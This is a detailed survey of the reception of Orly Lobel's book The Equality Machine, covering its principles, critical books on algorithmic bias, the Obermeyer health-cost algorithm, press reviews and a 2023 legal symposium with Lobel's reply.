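# Reception and criticism of Orly Lobel's The Equality Machine

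## The book's argument and the critical works it answers

*The Equality Machine* is a book on artificial intelligence (AI) and discrimination. The American publisher PublicAffairs released it in October 2022. Its author, Orly Lobel, is a law professor at the University of San Diego, where she directs the Center for Employment and Labor Policy. She had earlier written one book on employee mobility and another on the lawsuit between the toy makers Mattel and MGA.

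The best-known books on algorithms at the time were warnings. In this debate, an algorithm is a set of computer instructions that turns data about a person into a score, a ranking or a decision. In machine learning, the branch of AI mostly at issue, the software derives its own rules from past examples, called training data. Algorithmic bias is a pattern in such a system's outputs that systematically disadvantages a group of people. Lobel accepts that this bias exists and does harm, but she argues that people can also deliberately design and govern digital systems to detect or reduce inequality. She calls such a system an equality machine.

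### The argument and its nine principles

Lobel starts with the employers, doctors and officials whose decisions software is taking over, and who already discriminate, often without noticing. Stephanie Bornstein, in *The Machine in the Mirror*, quotes Lobel's statement on page 5 that human decision-making is "inherently limited, flawed, and biased". Lobel concedes on page 7 that an algorithm trained on the record of those decisions will repeat them unless its designers direct it otherwise. But designers can run the algorithm on thousands of cases, compare the results for women and men, and change it. In a podcast interview, Future Hindsight's *AI for Equality* (2022), she called this a "digital paper trail" that auditors can check. Human bias is harder to change. Economists have exposed it in hiring for some twenty years by sending employers identical résumés under different names, and Lobel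 complains in another podcast, Gates's *I have three girls; the second one is bionic*, that the results hardly change.

Lobel's remaining premise is that digitization will not stop. "The train has left the station", she writes on page 2, so a society can only choose what to use the technology for.

One of her examples is the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device incidents, which did not record the patient's gender. Computer scientists wrote an algorithm that searched the reports for gendered pronouns, and it revealed an imbalance that nobody could see before. Of 340,000 reports of injury or death, 67 percent concerned women (p. 149, quoted in *The Health Equity Machine?*, an essay by Jessica L. Roberts, a health-law professor at the University of Houston). The figure does not give the risk per device, which would require knowing how many devices women and men use.

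The book has an introduction, ten chapters and an epilogue. After an opening chapter on why such machines are needed, the parts carry the names Mind, Body, Senses, Heart and Soul, and move from hiring and pay through health, voice assistants and images to dating, sex robots and care in the home, as 李 and 李 (2026), in *＜書評＞オーリー・ローベル著『平等を作る機械』*, a review in Japanese, set out chapter by chapter. The introduction lays down nine guiding principles, which Roberts locates on pages 5 to 12 and which come to this in outline:

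1. Welcome technology as good without requiring it to be perfect.
2. Treat mistakes as chances to learn, and correct them.
3. Scale up what succeeds and learn from experiments.
4. Make equality a goal of technology.
5. Collect the data that reveal inequality.
6. Treat technology as a public good.
7. Build AI that challenges stereotypes.
8. Regulate with foresight and for social ends.
9. Decide deliberately and inclusively how technology develops.

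They are broad enough that few people would reject them. Vido (2023), in *Digital dreams*, observed that Lobel seldom returns to them explicitly, and that her belief in AI's inevitable spread shapes the book more than they do. The fifth is the most contentious. Privacy law often demands data minimization, the rule that an organization should collect no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. But Lobel holds that "we cannot correct what we don't measure" (page 19), and that an algorithm may discriminate less if the law lets it take account of gender and race (page 301). Because she has a low opinion of human judgment, she also opposes putting too much faith in the human in the loop, a requirement that a person review or approve an automated decision.

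### The comparative standard

None of the nine principles specifies how good a system has to be before anyone uses it. Lobel would judge a system against the human practice it would replace, not against perfection. On page 297 she asks whether an algorithm is "safer, fairer, and more unbiased relative to what came before it". By that standard, a crash alone doesn't show that a self-driving taxi has failed, because its crash rate has to be compared with that of human drivers on comparable roads.

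The standard requires somebody to measure the human practice in the same way as the machine, and for many decisions nobody has done so. The machine can also fail the standard if people do better. In the Future Hindsight interview, Lobel also asked whether people or machines have the better prospect of improving. That comparison almost automatically favours software, since a developer can retrain a program more easily than an employer can retrain a workforce.

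Lobel's argument is also ambiguous about what a system should be compared with. The sentence on page 297 compares it with what came before. Lobel's later article *The Law of AI for Good*, published in the Florida Law Review in 2023, compares it with what humans or machines can currently achieve. The later test is stricter, because a tool can beat the old practice and still be worse than another tool its makers could have built from the same data.

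### Four critical books

In the late 2010s, public and scholarly opinion began to turn against technology companies and their products, a shift known as the techlash. Readers often conflate four of its landmark books, although each attributes the problem to a different cause.

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil (2016), a mathematician who once worked on Wall Street, argues that the mathematical models now used in decisions about jobs, loans and insurance are opaque and unregulated, and that people cannot contest the results even when they are wrong. Scientific American's review of the book lists the three traits that make a model a "weapon of math destruction" as opacity, scale and damage. O'Neil's opening example is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., who was well regarded by her principal and her pupils' parents. The school district dismissed her over a low score from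 a statistical model of her pupils' progress, and nobody could explain the score to her. O'Neil's proposed remedy includes audits of algorithms, which is similar to what Lobel wants.

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble argues that people treat Google much like a public library when it is an advertising business with a near-monopoly, and that its commercial interests shape what it shows about people with little power. Her central example is the search for "black girls", which for years returned pornography among the first results. She argues that a better algorithm would not be enough because the incentive to sell attention would remain, so she calls for regulation and public alternatives to commercial search.

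*Automating Inequality* (2018), by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, describes a "digital poorhouse" in which welfare institutions use new software to continue an old American practice of sorting, policing and deterring the poor. Indiana denied a million applications for health care, food stamps and cash benefits over three years, after a new automated system began to treat any mistake on a form as a failure to cooperate. The software did much of what a state trying to shrink its welfare rolls might want, so making it more accurate would not change that purpose.

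Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, traces the problem back furthest. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she argues that racism enters technology at the design stage, through assumptions that designers take for neutral. One of her examples is a 2016 beauty contest in which software judges chose almost exclusively white winners from entrants around the world. She calls the general pattern the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South. In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in *Science*, she defines it as automated systems that "hide, speed, and deepen racial discrimination" while appearing technically neutral.

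### What Lobel says of them

Lobel herself draws the contrast with the critics, though others have sharpened it. On page 3 of her book, she lists best-sellers that tell "horror stories about technology gone wrong"; Roberts quotes the phrase without repeating the titles. On page 1079 of her 2023 article, she cites all four books (Benjamin's under its subtitle, as *The New Jim Code*), together with Sara Wachter-Boettcher's *Technically Wrong* and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, as products of the techlash. She writes that worries about technology's failures are "not unfounded", but that they often rest on distorted analysis and lead to limited or mistaken policy.

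The passage judges the books as a genre. It lists their titles without saying what any of them argues, so a reader could not learn from it that O'Neil and Noble want different things. Lobel is no more specific in the podcast that Gates produced, where she names O'Neil's, Eubanks's and Benjamin's books but not Noble's. She calls such titles alarmist but grants that much of what they describe is happening. Her complaint about the examples is more specific. According to the article, writers keep retelling a handful of failures and leave out how they ended. Its example is Amazon, which built a hiring tool that marked women down but tested it for bias and never used it.

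Supporters have drawn a sharper contrast between the book and the critical works it answers. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, sets it against "the usual screed" about surveillance and biased data in his essay *Technology is Not the Boogeyman*. On its page for the book, the publisher presents Lobel as defending a technology "under fire". Such publicity leaves the book open to the charge of techno-optimism, the belief that technical progress will largely solve social problems. It also obscures some overlap between Lobel and the critics. Frank Pasquale, who wrote one of the critical works, *The Black Box Society*, endorsed Lobel's book, and Bornstein points out that legal scholars who began by warning about algorithms had since moved on to repairing them.

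No public reply to Lobel from O'Neil, Noble, Eubanks or Benjamin has been found, though a remark in a lecture or an interview would be easy to miss. Scienceline's *Algorithms can help us combat racial bias if we use them wisely* (2023), published about three months after the book came out, reported a discussion at New York University in which Benjamin addressed the general question. She said technology "can play a role", provided that people take the social infrastructure seriously. She was not speaking about Lobel, but the remark suggests that she does not reject technology outright.

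### One algorithm, several conclusions

Both camps cite a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) analyzed the program's racial bias in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in Science. Lobel discusses the case on page 146 of her book, and Benjamin wrote her commentary to accompany the study.

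Hospitals run care-management programs with limited places for people with complex illnesses. The software predicted a patient's costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. Cost was a proxy for the need for care, which is hard to measure. Patients scoring at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the system prompted doctors to consider those at or above the 55th.

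The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients had $1,801 less spent on their care per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons such as transport, work and child care, low trust in medicine, and discrimination by doctors. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage was not a reason. Because the score predicted cost accurately, this lower spending gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, which made the score a biased predictor of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

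The study measured the effect of a correction in three ways, which later accounts tend to blur.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the marginal patients are equally ill | Black share of patients who qualify automatically | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| New software trained to predict active chronic conditions instead of cost | Black share of the highest-risk group | 14.1% | 26.7% |
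| The manufacturer's model with a target that combines health and cost | Excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores | 48,772 | 7,758 |

The often-quoted rise to 46.5 percent was thus calculated for an ideal case, and no hospital achieved it. The last row is closer to practice. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients, confirmed the bias, and worked with the researchers on a new target that reduced the bias by 84 percent without requiring any other change to the model.

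Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix biases of this sort if they choose the target carefully. The case fits Lobel's argument, since people found a mistake in a machine, measured it and largely removed it, as her second principle recommends. Later work has partly automated the search for such mistakes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a tool called AEquity to the same kind of data, and the tool could identify the least biased of several possible targets from 1,024 patient records.

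Benjamin accepts the figures and praises the study, but she thinks the repair does not go far enough. In her account, Black patients do not "cost less" so much as hospitals and insurers value them less. The new target allocates places in one program more fairly, but it leaves the $1,801 gap unchanged, and the same patients still receive less care everywhere else. She fears that talk of biased algorithms will draw attention away from the discrimination that produced the data. Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* adds that the developers could have learned from existing social and historical scholarship that low spending is a poor sign of good health. Lobel also calls for tackling the root causes of inequality, beyond any particular technology (page 308), but she doubts that better tools should wait for that.

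Others would restrict the tool itself. Lobel cites a proposal by Pasquale and Gianclaudio Malgieri to treat some AI systems as unlawful by default until the developer shows that they do not discriminate. Under such a rule, the manufacturer would have had to look for the bias before selling the product. Lobel objects that delay also harms the patients whom a decent tool would have identified in the meantime.

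The comparative standard does not easily settle which of these positions is right. The study has no figure for whom doctors would have chosen without a score. When they had one, 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if enrollment had been random among patients with the same scores and 26.9 percent if the sickest by predicted health had been enrolled. The doctors' judgment corrected very little, which supports Lobel. But the original tool fails the stricter reading of her standard, because a better one was available from the same data. The researchers could establish this only because they had the program's inputs, outputs and target, which Benjamin notes most analysts of widely used commercial algorithms never get.

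## Reviews in magazines and journals

Press reviewers mostly liked *The Equality Machine*, though few examined any of its cases as closely as researchers had examined the health-care algorithm. Readers often see only extracts from these reviews that Lobel or her publisher chose, and at least one extract leaves out the reviewer's reservations.

### The favourable reviews

The Economist gave the book its most prominent notice, naming it one of the best books of 2022. Year-End Lists, a website that collects such selections, lists it under science and technology with Siddhartha Mukherjee's *The Song of the Cell* and Ed Yong's *An Immense World*. In its citation, which Lobel reproduces on her website, the magazine praises her "intellectual jiu-jitsu". Lobel agrees that AI can be biased, and concludes that people should speed up the technology to fix its defects.

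The magazine also reviewed the book together with *Escape from Model Land*, a book on the limits of mathematical models by Erica Thompson of the London School of Economics. That review was out by 3 December 2022, when The Capital Spectator's *Daily Archives* (2022) quoted from it. Its second half is available in a bilingual repost on a Chinese website, The Economist's *人工智能带来公平(2)* (2022). The reviewer notes there that Lobel's call to use more personal information challenges "data-privacy orthodoxy". Lobel would also loosen intellectual-property rules, with care, so that outsiders can see how an algorithm decides. She raises the idea of affirmative action in AI as well. For example, an algorithm that shows advertisements for highly paid jobs to men, because men mostly got such jobs in the past, could show them equally to women.

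The reviewer credits both authors with "a healthy realism" and raises no objection to Lobel in this half, though one of Thompson's ideas could have supported one. Thompson uses the term "Hawkmoth Effect" for a model going wrong because its structure leaves out something important. Such errors can mislead more than inaccurate data and are harder to correct. Lobel's claim that an algorithm is easier to fix than a mind therefore holds best when someone already knows what is wrong with the algorithm. The health-care score predicted costs well, so checking only its accuracy would have revealed no fault.

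Only extracts of the reviews in Science and Harvard Magazine are available. The Science reviewer, who is unnamed in the extract, approves of Lobel's wish to use imperfect technologies now instead of waiting for unattainable standards of fairness. The Harvard Magazine extract mostly describes the book, which begins with Lobel's daughter, who has diabetes and uses smartphone apps to help track her blood sugar.

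Inside Higher Ed, an American news site about universities, published a friendly, full-length review. Its reviewer hopes that AI will one day show teachers of very large online courses when to step in and when to hold back, and finds some grounds in the book for "academic techno-optimism". The reviewer expects the discussion of sex robots to cause the most controversy. Lobel doubts that big technology companies will put inclusion first without scrutiny, regulation and advocacy, so the reviewer does not read the book as a defence of them. The reviewer regrets only that Lobel does not discuss higher education.

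### Kirkus and the promotional quotations

Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that booksellers and librarians use to choose books, was more guarded. Its reviewer calls the book an "enthusiastic yet measured argument" based on the premises that equality is today's foremost moral imperative and that technology is a public good. The reviewer says Lobel rejects both utopian and dystopian views and wants public policy to guide AI along a progressive but business-friendly path. The reviewer expects many readers to find this a convincing road map, but says those "outside Lobel's political lens" may fault her premises or her direction. The review also says the final section "lightly dismisses" potential criticisms, and ends by calling the book "compelling, hopeful, potentially divisive".

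The publisher's page for Lobel's book quotes only the opening line of this review. Lobel is more candid on her own site, where she includes "potentially divisive" but also omits the remark about dismissed criticisms. The publisher also shortened the extract from Science, but that cut changes little. It removes the subject of the "masterful analysis", the many "inequitable dimensions of digital existence", but keeps the reviewer's remark that Lobel describes both the opportunities and the discrimination that come with new technologies.

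The publisher's page also quotes a phrase from The Economist, "a refreshing counterbalance to alarmist commentary". LSE's *Escape from Model Land book reviews* uses the same phrase to promote Thompson's book. The Economist reviewed the two books together, so the phrase probably referred to both.

One of the quotations is the publisher's own description of the book, which also appears higher up on the page, rather than a review. The publisher credits the passage, which begins "With provocative insights in every chapter", to the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors that drafts influential statements of American law. The Institute printed it in a member-news item about Lobel on 12 October 2022, six days before publication, but introduced it with the words "From the book's description". The publisher's attribution may have been an oversight.

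A promotional quotation leaves out the rest of the review, and an endorsement, which publishers usually solicit before a book comes out, is not evidence that the endorser checked the examples. The endorsers' identities can still be informative. Pasquale, though himself a critic of opaque algorithms, calls Lobel "deeply aware of technology's virtues and limits". Daniel Solove, a prominent privacy scholar, recommends the book to both optimists and pessimists, although its case for collecting more data conflicts with much of privacy law. Neither endorses any of her policy proposals.

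### Vido's critique

Vido's March 2023 review in the Australian magazine *Inside Story* contains the most detailed criticism in the press. Vido shares Lobel's aim of greater equality, although Kirkus had expected objections from readers who do not share her politics. He finds many of her examples compelling, especially those in which software searches a large body of data and people then decide what to do. He thinks it would be unfair to call her a techno-optimist in the strict sense, but, like Bodie in *Dreams and Dystopia*, he sees a strong thread of techno-optimism in the book. His main complaint is that Lobel gives little detail about how to separate the technology from the unequal systems that produced it.

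Vido attributes much of Lobel's case to fatalism. He argues that she takes the spread of AI as given and so asks for more of it even where existing practice offers little to build on. His example is the chapter on sex robots. Lobel is "appalled" by the racial stereotypes of the sex-doll industry, and sees some emancipatory potential in robots made for women. But Vido thinks she asks for an open mind mainly because she believes the robot revolution is happening anyway. His criticism is sound for single products. Even if AI keeps spreading, a company or a legislature can refuse a particular use of it, as Amazon did with the hiring tool that Lobel cites. But where institutions have already adopted the software, as hospitals had in the health-care case, her premise is true and his objection is much weaker.

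Vido also objects to the credit that Lobel gives technology for #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment and assault. The journalists Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey broke the story of the film producer Harvey Weinstein's crimes, with the help of sources who faced intimidation. Lobel mentions their reporting, but concludes that the movement is one of the most powerful examples of technology's role in holding people to account. Vido accepts that technology was important, so he and Lobel disagree about how important, and neither has a way to measure that. Measuring it would require a comparison with similar reporting that did not spread online, or with hashtags that had no reporting behind them. On Vido's account, the reporting came first and set off the movement, which is a fair reason to emphasize the reporters.

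Vido then turns to the record of social media. He recalls that commentators once credited it with the Arab Spring, but says all kinds of political actors have since used the same platforms, and he connects Meta's with political violence from Myanmar to Kenya. He complains that Lobel does not dwell on this. In 李 and 李's somewhat different summary of the same chapter, Lobel weighs technical support for social movements against losses of safety, privacy and free expression, and concedes that the contest between good and harmful uses may resemble whack-a-mole. She expects better technology to ease the trade-off, but the history Vido recounts gives some reason to doubt this.

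Vido's argument about work is better supported. Lobel presents platforms on which employees can share grievances or record misconduct, and software that scans all of a company's communications for signs of misconduct. Vido writes that in these examples the employer always seems to hold the data. He adds that employers, lobbyists and lawmakers have spent decades weakening workers' ability to organize, particularly in the United States. He gives no figures for that decline and does not examine the tools individually.

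The objection fits some of them better than others. Software that reads everyone's messages adds to what an employer knows. Pay data can also inform employees, and 李 and 李 report that Lobel's third chapter includes tools that help them negotiate their salaries. Still, an employee who learns that she earns less than a colleague needs some way to press for equal pay, such as a union or a competing offer, and the software provides neither.

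Vido ends with Lobel's warning against being "on the outside, merely criticising". He replies that the most significant advances in equality have come from people on the outside, though he names none of them there. The two writers use "outside" differently. Lobel means people who criticize without creating anything, while Vido means people who lack power in the institutions they want to change, many of whom have proposed specific reforms.

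The successes the book describes often needed both outsiders and insiders. In one that Vido praises, an analysis of decades of US Supreme Court transcripts showed how often people interrupted the female justices, and the Court then changed its rules to have the justices ask questions in order of seniority. In the health-care case, outside researchers found the bias and worked with the manufacturer to change the model.

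Lobel acknowledges the limit that Vido wants her to respect, writing that technology alone will never correct society's biases (p. 308, in the passage on root causes that Roberts quotes). Vido concedes that she is "not blind" to this. His complaint still holds in a narrower form, because in that passage she says other measures are necessary but doesn't describe them.

### Why would a company use one?

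In his Hebrew review *Can the Equality Machine Work*, Eran Toch (2023), of Tel Aviv University's engineering faculty, asks what would make companies deploy the systems Lobel describes. He finds her argument about the technology's potential convincing. He writes that software applies explicit definitions, keeps records and allows experiments, so researchers can study its decisions without having to guess, as they would with a human judge, whether it is more lenient after lunch.

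But he thinks the way technology companies work keeps them from doing this voluntarily. He borrows the phrase "economies of virtue" from the researcher Thao Phan and her co-authors to describe how companies fund research on AI ethics and attend the conferences, while the technology that gets deployed is facial recognition for the police. He fears that a naive reader of Lobel could conclude that companies will eventually do the right thing because the right people work there. He grants that she qualifies this impression, but he does not think the qualification is central to the book. Inside Higher Ed's reviewer gave her scepticism about the industry much more weight. Both readings have some support, since Lobel asks for regulation but, as Vido notes, takes many of her examples from innovative companies.

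Toch also doubts that fuller data will help by itself, which challenges the fifth of Lobel's nine principles. Google and Facebook already know a great deal about people, and he suspects that they use this knowledge mainly to sell advertising. Lenders' detailed credit scores also did not prevent the subprime mortgage crisis.

Toch's best evidence is a minor example from the book, a tool that the Swiss government developed so that companies can check whether they pay women and men equally. Toch points out that a 2020 law requires companies with 100 or more workers to analyse their pay and report the results to workers and shareholders. The tool only makes the analysis easier. He doesn't think governments can always impose such obligations, however. He recalls that Apple and Google won outright when France, Germany and Australia disagreed with them over the design of Covid-19 contact-tracing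 apps.

### The medical-device figure

Vido and Roberts repeat the book's figure that 67 percent of 340,000 medical-device reports concerned women. Vido lists it among cases in which AI revealed "significant gender bias", and Roberts lists it among previously undetected disparities. The shares for women and men add up to 100 percent, so the total apparently excludes reports in which the patient's gender could not be determined by searching for pronouns. If reports about women contain pronouns more often than reports about men, this method overstates women's share.

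Even if the count were perfect, calculating rates would require both the number of women and the number of men who use the devices. The 67 percent comes to 227,800 reports about women, compared with 112,200 about men. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people use the devices and that each report concerns a different person.

| Women's share of the 10 million users | Reports per 1,000 women | Reports per 1,000 men | Women's rate divided by men's |
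|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.6 | 22.4 | 2.03 |
| 67% | 34.0 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 28.5 | 56.1 | 0.51 |

So the same reports are compatible with twice the risk for women, equal risk or half the risk. The last column depends only on women's share of users, not on the total number of users.

An overall rate could still mislead, because some devices, such as contraceptive implants, are only for women. If a few of these caused most of the reports, regulators would need to look at those products. If women fared worse than men with the same pacemakers or artificial hips, the more likely fault would be in designs or trials that had neglected women's bodies. Researchers would have to compare women and men who have used the same device for the same length of time to tell which explanation is right. The figure is a good reason to start such an inquiry, and it supports Lobel's demand that agencies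 record gender. But it does not meet her own comparative standard for evidence of bias, which requires rates for both sides of a comparison.

### A review from Osaka

In 2026, 李 and 李, who teach at the University of Osaka, drew lessons from the book for universities, a subject that Inside Higher Ed's reviewer had wanted Lobel to take up. Universities increasingly use algorithms to recruit and select students, and 李 and 李 want fairness to count in those decisions alongside efficiency and accurate prediction. They call Lobel's outlook promising and indispensable, but add their own caution that AI easily misses exceptions and the meaning people give to their experience. They therefore expect research based on interviews and observation to matter more as the use of AI grows.

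They object that Lobel concentrates on equality between individuals and so leaves out resistance to digital technology and inequality between countries and regions. The cases they list come from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, all wealthy countries. Lobel does write, on a page that Roberts cites, that inequality is far worse for people with the least digital access. But that sentence is about individuals, and a hiring tool that treats two applicants in San Diego equally does nothing for a country whose hospitals and employers cannot afford such software. The missing discussion of resistance may follow from the fatalism that Vido criticized, since an author who believes the technology cannot be stopped has little reason to ask why some people reject it.

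## The 2023 symposium of legal scholars and Lobel's reply

Many of Lobel's proposals depend on law, which most press reviewers treated briefly. In March 2023 legal scholars discussed the book on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The *Symposium on Orly Lobel's "The Equality Machine"* consists of an introduction, eleven essays and a reply by Lobel. Rachel Arnow-Richman, an employment-law professor at the University of Florida, was its lead organizer.

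The contributors include specialists in health, credit, criminal justice and national security. Their essays help show where the argument runs into difficulty in each field, but they are a poor guide to what legal scholars in general thought. Organizers tend to invite people who find a book worth discussing, and these contributors knew that Lobel would answer them. Slobogin, Bornstein and Gillis had already reached similar conclusions in their own work, and none of the four people who wrote the critical books took part. The series also helped to promote the book. A note above every post mentions The Economist's award, and the note above Lobel's reply advertises her book talks. The essays' warm tone is therefore unsurprising, and their reservations are more informative than their praise.

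In her introduction, *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, Arnow-Richman calls Lobel's thesis "seductive if controversial". In *Reply to the Dream Team*, Lobel approvingly repeats Arnow-Richman's remark that the human mind is the ultimate "black box" because people cannot observe their own errors.

### Making hidden choices visible

In *Discrimination and the Human Algorithm*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley gives the example of a judge who sentences a man to a longer term than a woman and never mentions gender in the explanation. AIs, by contrast, "have to show their work", he writes. He suspects that much of the backlash arises because people can see the discrimination, not because AI has a worse record than humans.

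That is too generous to much of the software on the market. A rejected applicant usually can't test a program the way its developer can. In *Ensuring a Future That Advances Equity in Algorithmic Employment Decisions*, Yang (2020) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that vendors often refuse to disclose how their systems work, citing intellectual property. Jenny Yang had chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. In her reply, Lobel endorses Lemley's line but also wants the law to mandate much more access to data, which suggests that the technology is not open by default.

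Yang's testimony also raises a legal difficulty for the comparative standard, on which Lemley relies. Under US employment law, a hiring algorithm could be illegal even if it discriminates less than human recruiters do, though supporters of these algorithms often argue that the law should permit it. Once a plaintiff shows that a test disproportionately excludes one group, the employer has to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available.

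Talia Gillis of Columbia Law School is more careful than Lemley about the conditions for transparency. When a mortgage broker quotes one borrower a higher rate than another, the reason may be a greater risk of default, a lack of other offers or bias, and it may be impossible to tell which. In *The Transparency Machine*, Gillis thinks researchers could more easily examine the reasons for a pricing algorithm's decision.

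Gillis also expects algorithms to force a choice that lawmakers have been able to avoid. Scholars disagree about whether the rule against disparate impact, meaning a neutral policy with unequal effects, exists to catch hidden intent or to remove unjustified disparities whatever the intent. The distinction may hardly matter with human lenders, because nobody can see their intentions. But an algorithm can predict defaults without any intent behind it, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a more equal result. Measuring that result requires demographic data, but US law limits what lenders outside the mortgage market may collect. Gillis also faults the European Union's 2021 draft AI law for leaving algorithmic discrimination undefined and relying on a human in the loop. Lobel agrees with her throughout and calls that reliance "simply erroneous".

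Christopher Slobogin applies the argument to American prisons. By his figures, the United States imprisons six times as many people per head as Western Europe and imposes sentences three times as long. He would use statistical risk assessment to identify the offenders most likely to commit further violent crimes, who make up less than 20 percent of prisoners, and release most of the others early. Such an assessment estimates how often the state would detain people needlessly and how often it would release people wrongly. He would have legislators set accuracy thresholds and either force companies to release their data or pay universities to do the work. He also holds that nobody should get a longer sentence because of risk without a full hearing and a lawyer.

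Slobogin also points out that Lobel would usually let an algorithm consider race and gender but does not address whether this violates equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that limits how government may classify people. He sketches a defence based on the effects of racialized policing, which mean that a Black person with three arrests may pose no greater risk than a white person with one. Developers could train the algorithm separately on each group, so that race decided only which version a court used and was not itself a risk factor. He compares this to the different fitness thresholds that parts of the military set for men and women.

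The comparison is weakest for race because American courts scrutinize racial classifications more strictly than sex classifications, and choosing an algorithm by race is still a racial classification. Lobel praises Slobogin's research and repeats that considering protected identities can be the more promising way to combat bias, but she does not mention the constitutional question.

### Amazon's hiring tool and the attention to bad news

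Stephanie Bornstein, also at Florida, begins with the slow progress of employment law. Congress outlawed sex discrimination in pay in 1963, yet the gender pay gap has stayed at around 20 percent for two decades. Bornstein looks to better hiring tools and takes two examples from the book. Pymetrics tests applicants with games and hides their identity from the employer. Blendoor trained its algorithm on measures of performance instead of the résumés of past hires, and reported that this led employers to hire more women and members of racial minorities.

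The Blendoor result is the company's own claim, and performance data can also be biased. In *Help Wanted*, a study of hiring software, Rieke and Bogen (2018) explain that if managers rate men too generously, a model trained on their ratings may predict that men will perform better.

Bornstein and Lemley both use Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as a warning but describe it differently. Bornstein, citing pages 56 to 61 of the book, writes that the tool learned to penalize applicants for signs of female identity. Lemley writes that it found that the two best predictors of success were "being named Jared and playing lacrosse".

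Bornstein's version matches the original report. Dastin (2018) broke the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five people who knew the project. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, each trained to recognize some 50,000 terms from past résumés. These had been collected over ten years, mostly from men. The system penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Dastin's report does not mention Jared or lacrosse.

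Those details come from a different product. Rieke and Bogen attribute them to an unnamed résumé-screening company. Yang describes the two cases one after the other, citing Reuters for Amazon and an article in Quartz for Jared. The two articles appeared less than two weeks apart in October 2018, which may be how the stories merged.

Lemley's mistake affects his argument, because he goes on to say that Amazon's interviewers "end up hiring" lacrosse players named Jared, which nothing in Dastin's report supports. The Jared result may not reflect a human preference, since Yang warns that algorithms also pick up statistical noise, and a first name could easily be an example. Lemley's general point that software repeats past discrimination still holds, because the real Amazon case illustrates it well.

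Dastin's report also complicates Lobel's claim that Amazon never used the tool. The company said that its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". But Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires, though they did not rely on them alone, and the company did not dispute this. Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Meyer's (2018) summary for Fortune, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, gave only the discrimination as the reason in its headline. Amazon's engineers neutralized the terms they had found, but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in some other way. So this biased program was harder to repair than Lobel's contrast between software and minds suggests.

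In *Naïve Realism, Cognitive Bias, and the Benefits and Risks of AI*, Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado and a former software engineer, attributes the prominence of such failures to psychological biases. People pay more attention to bad news than to good (negativity bias), overweight whatever information comes to mind most easily (the availability heuristic), and tend to mistake their own limited experience for an accurate picture of the world. Social media make these biases worse by spreading extreme cases. Surden credits Lobel with making the effort to resist them, though he also calls the critics' work essential.

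Surden's account could explain excessive pessimism about AI, but he does not show that the pessimism is excessive. The same biases can also hide harm. Patients whom the health-cost algorithm ranked too low had no obvious way to find out, so their cases were unlikely to make the news before researchers analysed the data. A book full of success stories also makes successes easier to recall.

### Conditions for the benefits

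In *Cycles and Loops*, Pallavi Bugga and Nicholson Price of the University of Michigan accept that AI can be less biased than doctors, but they worry about what happens to it afterwards. They draw on the exclusion cycle, Ana Bracic's theory of how prejudice against a minority and the minority's response reinforce each other. In medicine, this cycle can occur without computers. A doctor's implicit bias leads to worse treatment, and the patient withdraws or demands better care. The doctor then labels the patient noncompliant or distrustful, which seems to confirm the original bias.

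Adding a medical AI that starts out unbiased does not necessarily break the cycle. In outline, it can go wrong like this:

1. The system begins by making equally good recommendations for all groups.
2. Biased doctors continue to treat some minority patients worse, and the records of that treatment become new training data.
3. Some of these patients withdraw from care, so the data contain less about them.
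4. The system updates itself on the new data and gradually picks up the bias.
5. Its recommendations for these patients get worse, more of them lose trust and withdraw, and the next update starts from still poorer data.

Patients may blame their doctor for a bad recommendation from the system because the doctor is the one who passes it on. That blame also feeds the original human cycle. The developers of this system could get everything right and still end up with a biased system. The health-cost algorithm was a simpler case, since its developers chose a bad target from the start.

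The cycle depends on the system learning from new records. A developer could freeze the system, but the problem would return whenever somebody retrained it on recent data. Bugga and Price present the cycle as a risk and give no measured case of it happening. A hospital could check for this by comparing the system's accuracy for each group of patients at launch and after every update. But Bugga and Price say that if all medical data come from biased practice, nobody has a record of unbiased care to compare the system with.

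They also don't expect a human in the loop to solve the problem reliably. A biased doctor may override a fair recommendation, and another may defer to a bad one because it came from a computer, a tendency known as automation bias. They hope for virtuous cycles, in which AI gradually makes doctors less biased, but think these will need careful design.

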